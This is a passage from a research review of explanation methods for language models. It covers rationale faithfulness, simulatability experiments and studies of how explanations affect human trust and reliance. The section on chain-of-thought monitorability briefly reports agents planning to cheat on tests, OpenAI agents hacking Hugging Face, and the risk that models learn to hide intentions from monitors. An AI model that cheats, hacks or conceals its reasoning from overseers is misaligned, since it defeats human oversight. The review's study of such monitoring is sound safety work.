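Admoni and colleagues used the same kind of training to make rationales depend on the same words as the answers. On the commonsense questions, the average correlation under LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. Training the model only to imitate the best rationales, without contrasting them with bad ones, lowered the correlation to 0.11. On two other sets of questions, the correlation improved by roughly 10–14% when the trained model also gave the answers, but results were mixed when the original model gave them.

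The gains did not carry over between attribution methods. A model trained with LIME improved mainly when measured with LIME. Admoni and colleagues report that LIME and Integrated Gradients agree moderately about which rationales are best, because they rank the same rationale first about 20% of the time and their top three overlap by about 60%. But with five rationales to rank, two unrelated rankings would produce the same figures on average. The training therefore seems to improve agreement with one definition of importance, not faithfulness in general.

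A different approach is to train a model on the results of interpretability experiments. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from three methods covered earlier: descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, outcomes of activation patching, and the effect of removing a hint. In the hint task, Qwen3-8B had to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the words "Hint: A", and if so, to what. Training raised its share of completely correct predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. Before training, it almost always predicted no change. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached 58.1%. For activation patching, the scores were 64.0% for Qwen and 54.1% for Llama.

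Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own computations. The feature descriptions suggest, more narrowly, that having similar hidden states matters more than being the same model. Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen did, but the older Llama 3 8B described them just as well. A model trained only on features could also describe complete hidden states to some extent, so the skill extended beyond the training data.

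Training changes the copy that gives the explanations while the original stays fixed, so the explainer is, strictly speaking, a different model from the one it explains. It also learns any errors in the labels. Predicting the effect of one known hint is also a very different task from reporting an unknown cause unprompted. Li and colleagues themselves recommend checking such explanations with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

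### What imperfect reasoning text can reveal

Companies also use chains of thought to watch for dangerous behaviour, and for that purpose a chain doesn't have to describe the whole computation. An agent's written plan to cheat on a test is useful evidence even if other agents cheat without writing it down. A chain that mentions no such plan is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running.

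The argument is strongest for difficult tasks, because a plan too complicated to work out internally has to appear in the text in some form. Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot succeed without it, which fits Lanham and colleagues' results for algebra.

Newer models depend less on writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought could be monitored, and said the model could complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its chains of thought remained legible and informative. Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought may also teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

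Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five indicators, including faithfulness scores and the benefit of reading the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some of the indicators, but none has published all five. Developers measure the benefit of reading the chain by comparing a monitor that sees a model's reasoning and actions with one that sees only its actions. A large gap between the two monitors would justify reading the chains even if they often left out a hint. If the gap shrank with each new model, that would be a reason to be wary of relying on the chains.

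## Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers test whether people who have seen a model's explanations can predict what it will do next better than people who haven't, much as a monitor that reads a chain of thought can be compared with one that doesn't. Such predictions would be useful to a copy editor, for example, who could check the sentences a chatbot tends to miscorrect and skip the rest. Prediction is also easier to score than "understanding", which has no agreed measure.

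### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the help of explanations. Success is strong evidence that an explanation works, because the experiment tests it in its intended use. But experts' time is expensive, and a result from one hospital task may not hold for another.

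A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that people without special training can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output. This costs less than testing doctors or other experts on their real work. It also allows more participants and lets researchers vary one factor at a time, such as time pressure. However, the results may not carry over to experts doing their real work.

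A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure, such as the number of features in an explanation, instead of testing people. It is the cheapest type of evaluation, but it shows something about users only if the measure tracks what helps them, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly after experiments with people have validated the approach. That condition is hard to meet. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) knew of no automatic metric that had been shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality.

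### How a simulatability test works

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test of it that later studies build on. For a model that judges film reviews, it has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 reviews with the correct labels and the model's verdicts, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's verdicts on new reviews.
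3. They study the same 16 reviews again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the verdicts on the new reviews a second time.

The score is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output for a given input. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual version, participants see a review, the model's output for it and an altered copy of the review, and predict the output for the copy. They then repeat the task with an explanation of the original output.

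The test is invalid if the explanation reveals the model's answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the probability that the model assigns to its prediction, so anyone who sees one beside a review can read the prediction from it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies in which people saw explanations for the same inputs whose outputs they had to predict. Their own forward test uses different reviews for the explanations and the predictions.

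An explanation can also leak a model's answer indirectly, by revealing the correct one. If a model usually answers history questions correctly, an explanation that mentions the right date will help people predict its answers. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that uses a language model as the predictor, warns that such an explanation can help even if the method that produced it uses no information about the model's internals. To prevent such leaks, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model verdicts, so that participants could not succeed by working out the true label. They also required a prediction for every item, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few easy cases could look better than it was.

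Everyone sees the 16 reviews twice, and the second look might improve their predictions even without explanations. The design lacks a control group that never sees explanations, so it can't measure how much.

### Small gains on text

Any such practice effect must have been small, because participants' predictions improved little. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates. Before seeing explanations of the film-review model, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of its verdicts. Afterwards, their accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, depending on the method, and no change was significant. The uncertainty was about ten points either way, so the study could have missed a useful benefit.

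LIME did better with a model that predicted people's incomes from census records, raising participants' accuracy by 11.3 points. A method that shows a similar example from the training data raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. These were the only significant results in two sets of ten comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for its set.

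Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a verdict. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, although it raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help people predict a model.

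Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Arora and colleagues tried to make the task easier for their 173 participants, who had to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. Participants saw a test review without explanations after every two training reviews, so they had less to remember. They could also edit each review and watch the model's confidence change.

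The editing was a second test. Participants tried to lower the model's confidence in its verdict without changing the hotel stay that the review described. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim originally meant by counterfactual simulation, in which a person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

| Explanation during training | Verdicts predicted | Test verdicts flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence on test reviews |
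|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved prediction, but the list of cue words more than doubled the share of verdicts that people could flip by editing the text. The list came from a linear model trained to copy BERT's verdicts, and it contained the 20 words most strongly linked to each verdict. Integrated Gradients helped people edit while the highlights were on the screen, but not afterwards.

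Arora and colleagues also tested a linear classifier whose word weights are, in effect, the whole model, so showing people the weights is about as faithful as an explanation can be. Yet people predicted the classifier's verdicts about as poorly with the weights (54.5% accuracy) as without them (53.1%). A failed simulatability test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A person has to weigh all the words in a review to predict the verdict, but needs only a few important ones to lower the model's confidence.

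### Explanations in the model's own words

More recent studies mostly test explanations that language models write themselves, and several report that these clearly improve prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. People and two language models serving as judges saw the model's answer and predicted its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Both people and judges predicted better with the explanation. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points on average for the weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one. Whether the explanation was a chain of thought or a rationale made little difference.

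The judges' gains probably overstate how much the explanations helped them predict the model. On one type of variant, the weaker judge started at 40.5%, which is below chance. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from answering more often. The human participants had to guess every time, but facts in the explanation could still help them, whatever the model's reasons were. For example, someone who reads how fast a cheetah runs can better answer the question about the sports car.

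Longer outputs are harder to predict. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement for its medical suggestions. They suspect that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on skill than to those that depend on knowledge.

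Two studies that used models as the predictors reached different results on whether self-explanations help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations improved predictions for every model tested. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

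Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* illustrates its method with a heart-disease dataset, where a model's answer might follow from a few medical facts. *Would this change your answer?* looks at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. An explanation that sounds reasonable will often help people predict a model that behaves reasonably, but it helps little when the model behaves strangely, which is when users most need to predict it.

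### How people misread highlights

An explanation can also fail because people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with each word shaded red. A deeper shade meant the word had mattered more to the model. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the shades at random, so any pattern in the ratings other than the effect of shade had to come from the readers or the display.

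The shade had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word covers more of the screen in red. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, and words in long sentences got lower ones. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

Word length also affected ratings in a German study and in one that used real Integrated Gradients scores, while most of the other effects appeared in only one or two of the three studies. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found the length effect again in sentences from Wikipedia (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). They also found that neighbouring words matter, so that the shade of "New" can change how important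 "York" seems. A word's rating could move towards its neighbour's shade or away from it, and the pattern differed between random scores and SHAP scores.

None of these experiments tested whether the misreadings lead to worse predictions. The influence of word length may be harmless in practice, because shade had a much stronger effect. Discounting a red full stop is more worrying, because if the model relied on punctuation, the reader would miss the most useful information in the highlights.

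### The rationalisation trap

Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that this kind of misreading is to be expected with language. Everyone who speaks a language has a mostly unconscious mental model of how it works, built from experience. When an explanation of a language model leaves gaps, people fill them from that mental model and may not notice.

Whether an explanation helps depends on both its faithfulness and the reader. A faithful explanation helps the reader understand the model if it fits what she already believes or if she is willing to change her mind. Otherwise, she will look for reasons that fit her old beliefs. An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when she accepts it. If she is sceptical, she avoids a false belief but learns nothing about the model.

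In one of the hotel reviews, for example, the highlights linked "My" and "family" to the verdict "fake". Arora and colleagues suggest that fake reviews may dwell on outside matters instead of details of the hotel. This guess is sensible, but it draws on a human idea of how liars write, since the highlights show only that these words pushed the model towards "fake". Participants in that study could at least check such a guess by deleting the words and seeing how the model's confidence changed.

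*Beware the Rationalization Trap!* is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often people fall into the trap. Its requirement that explanations be complete is also too strict. The cue words in the hotel study only partly described an imitation of the model, yet they helped people more than anything else did. The thought experiment paper's suggestion to ask users questions along the way to check their understanding is better, and a simulatability test already does this.

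### Models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many recent studies have a language model make the predictions instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested how well models can stand in for human participants. They adapted five published studies with people and gave the tasks to 14 models that accept both text and images. The studies, none of which was a simulatability test, covered improving a classifier, learning a rule, deciding when to rely on a classifier, acting on a loan rejection and choosing a film.

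Four of the comparisons tested whether the models ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The fifth, for the loan study, tested whether models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. The average rank correlation over all five studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B the lowest, 0.31.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways, and half of those orders correlate positively with the human one. Some of the human differences were also small. In the study on learning a rule, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% in the three conditions, so the human order is itself uncertain. Models tended to agree with people more when the human difference was larger.

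The comparison failed on text. In the original study of reliance, people had to identify someone's profession from a short biography. Seeing similar examples improved their overall performance, but highlights did not. The models already did this so well without help that explanations could improve their performance only a little. Kenny and colleagues moved the result to an appendix and based their main analysis on a task with census records, although the text task is more relevant to explanations of language models.

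Hong and Roth's stronger judge had the same problem, since it predicted well from the start and gained only half as much as the weaker one. In *Would this change your answer?*, whether the trained explanations helped or hurt depended on the predictor. A researcher who uses a model as the predictor therefore needs data from the intended readers to show that the model resembles them.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to compare candidate explanations before a study with people, not to replace the study. That seems reasonable when the candidates are very different. This comparison won't reveal the misreadings that Schuff and colleagues found, because the models received the importance scores as numbers in the prompt rather than as red highlighting, which covers more area on a longer word.

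## Whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model

A copy editor reading a chatbot's correction has to decide whether to accept it. This is a different skill from predicting what the chatbot will do, because she could know which sentences it will change without knowing whether the changes are right. Researchers study this decision by showing people answers from a model that is sometimes wrong, then counting how many right and wrong answers they accept with and without an explanation.

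### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. If the copy editor rates a chatbot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale, the rating records her stated trust. If she accepts its correction, she relies on it. The two can come apart, since someone in a hurry may accept an answer she doesn't trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish these outcomes:

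| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts the answer | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects the answer | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is measured as the percentage of the model's wrong answers that people accept. This figure means little without the percentage of right answers they accept, because someone who rejects every answer has an over-reliance of zero.

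*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) examines when a model deserves trust. In this account, a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to a "contract", such as giving correct answers or ignoring a loan applicant's race, and accepts the risk that it won't. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

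Their example of unwarranted trust involves a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and an accurate model, so people who trust products that look good will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, their trust would not change. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Because unwarranted trust can still match how good a system is, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust does not have to be warranted.

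Many studies measure whether explanations increase trust, but an increase is desirable only if the model is trustworthy. Jacovi, Miller and their co-authors consider increasing distrust of an untrustworthy model a legitimate goal of explanation. They also imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss overall, but is usually right about one kind of case. An explanation that reveals this pattern makes the model useful, because people can follow it on those cases and ignore it on the rest. People's average level of trust should stay the same, because the model's average accuracy hasn't changed.

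Vasconcelos and her co-authors describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to think for themselves before getting the AI's help, for example by waiting for an explanation. This reduced over-reliance, and participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### More agreement, right or wrong

By 2020, several studies had reported that people make better decisions when a model explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. An explanation could have raised people's scores simply by leading them to follow the model more often, and people would have scored even higher by always following it.

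Bansal and his colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 users on three tasks that people and the model did about equally well: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually LIME highlights; for the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

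On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects were not visible in the averages. But with book reviews, explanations helped a little even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

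The team also tried giving arguments for two answers instead of one. An "adaptive" version added the second argument only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Part of the reason may be that a person who rejects the model's choice on a law school question still has to pick from the other three.

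### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and her co-authors think such results come from tasks where checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. For instance, checking an explanation of an answer about a passage requires reading both the explanation and the passage, so many people will reasonably accept the answer without checking. If this account is right, over-reliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier than working alone.

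In one study, 731 people solved mazes by choosing the real exit from four options. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance on small mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. On the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") are much harder to check against a maze, and they worked no better than a suggestion with no explanation.

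In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend on checking. But the maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is right, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model can explain a wrong answer without making a mistake that a reader would notice. The copy editor can look up a grammar rule, but someone reading a summary of a 300-page report has no similarly quick way to check it unless the summary gives the source of each claim.

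### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and noticed that participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how a model had reached it.

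Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing.

The finding about contradictions is based on only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. These contradictions arose naturally, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

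It is also unclear how the sources worked. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out that participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and suspect that the links helped mainly by looking credible. That would explain why participants relied more on right answers, but not why they relied less on wrong ones, since a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more convincing too. The people who did click may account for that drop.

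### Evidence in the same window

Warren and her co-authors made evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants judged a fact-checking system's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw each verdict and the system's certainty, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third read no explanation. Participants then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

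Participants used 73% of the system's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference. Participants used 39% of wrong verdicts when they read an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they read about the system's uncertainty, and 36% when they read no explanation.

Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People therefore seem to have used explanations in place of some of the evidence, although they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts as a result.

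The researchers conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system well with or without an explanation. This is plausible, but every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without it. In early trials, people asked to decide whether the claims were true often read the evidence and ignored the system. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the system.

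They had also removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some gave more weight to documents that contained statistics, but statistics are a poor sign of reliability because anyone can make them up.

People who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and to follow the system's verdicts more (0.43). The second figure needs checking, because the paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and following the verdicts within each of the three groups. The groups were similar in how much they trusted the system and how much they followed its verdicts, so it is hard to see how the overall correlation could be positive.

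### Answers that people cannot check

Users often lack both the knowledge and the documents to check an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation of a physics problem but could rarely solve one this hard. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

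There were 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's reasoning trace, which is its full chain of thought
- a summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by another model, that argued for the answer
- a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted, w:

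accuracy = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − w)

w = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the group without explanations, w = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation for the other groups gives the third column:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
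| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People accepted the most wrong answers after a one-sided explanation and the fewest after a two-sided one. The paper also directly reports the share of wrong answers people accepted, with slightly different figures. The trace group accepted 54.0% and the group without explanations accepted 54.2%, so there is no real sign that traces led people to accept more.

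Palod and his co-authors describe traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't quite fit that description. People who saw a trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers at most about two points more often. An explanation that only persuaded people would increase acceptance of both by similar amounts.

The last column has a similar problem. It shows false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, the group without explanations did worst, although the paper says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but acceptance of right answers rose by more, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong. The researchers attribute the high false trust without explanations to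 participants' limited knowledge of the topics.

People judged the model's answers equally accurately with traces and with two-sided explanations, but they accepted more right answers with traces and rejected more wrong ones with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations are the better choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm. They also help more when the model is often wrong, as it was here. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would be about 73% with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

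The sample is too small to settle much. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The largest difference in the table's third column is 11 points. Bansal and his colleagues had also tested two-sided explanations, with far more people, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Two-sided explanations are worth testing in a larger trial, especially since a chatbot can easily write both sides.

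Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided explanations received the highest share of positive responses, at 83%, compared with 57% for reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterward, while the traces were the text that DeepSeek-R1 produced before answering.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and made the right decision 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and made the right decision 67% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning.

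### Experts who doubt the model too much

People who know a subject well can make the opposite mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents. For some questions, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

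The researchers found that teams missed a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. Teams were especially likely to miss a correct suggestion when the other agent had repeated their own wrong answer. Confidence scores helped little, because following them when the players and an agent disagreed worked hardly better than guessing.

Players did abandon wrong answers 12% more often when they saw an explanation that cited specific clues from the question. This fits the maze experiments, since an expert can check a clue in seconds. However, the agents wrote their own explanations, so the ones that cited clues may have come from better agents or accompanied easier questions.

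The players also got better with practice. Their share of wrong final answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament.

### Telling people about a model's limits

A company could also warn users about a model's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK and a model for detecting skin cancer in photographs. Each person rated 15 predictions, each with a reliability score and a heat map of the image. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a lot. Other groups saw example predictions without this warning or received only basic information.

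The warning had some effect on ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for pre-existing differences between participants, such as how readily they trust AI in general. Participants' ratings also did not move closer to the model's real accuracy over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could not find out when the model had been wrong.

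Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they were told, but much of the difference they found comes from how they measured it. They looked at how far each rating was from the model's accuracy. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductory information about 3%. The model's accuracy differed between the sets, so the distance would vary even if everyone gave the same rating. The cases and the information explained similar shares of the variation in the ratings themselves, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

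The study also measured stated trust rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong prediction.

### Why practitioners adopt explanation tools

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines why people who build language systems use explanation methods. It is based on interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. Most wanted to justify a model's output to others, such as clients or regulators. Some wanted to find and fix errors. One data scientist said that explanations helped "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients".

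Explanations create unwarranted trust if they would also reassure clients about a bad model, though it is understandable that someone selling a product wants to reassure clients.

SHAP and LIME were the most popular methods, used by eight and seven of the interviewees. Eleven of the 15 said that the methods they used did not meet their needs. They described several obstacles that could lead a company to drop such tools:

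- Explanations take a lot of computing power and can arrive too late for a live product.
- The usual methods are impractical for very large models.
- Nobody maintains some of the software libraries.
- There is no agreed way to tell whether an explanation is good, or which of two conflicting ones to believe.

Explanations were a requirement in the work of seven of the fifteen interviewees, including some in finance and medicine, and an optional extra for five. The other three had treated them as neither. The sample is small, and the researchers caution against generalising from the percentages.

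In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that expert certification replace after-the-fact explanations of opaque models as the basis for users' trust. Qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, and certify its performance. Users could then rely on the system without understanding how it works, much as patients rely on a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

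Jacovi, Miller and their co-authors call trust of this kind extrinsic and point out that it is only as good as the tests behind it. A chatbot certified on newspaper articles may do badly on poetry. Certification also can't replace checking individual answers. Even if the copy editor knows that 95% of a chatbot's corrections are right, she still has to find the wrong ones.
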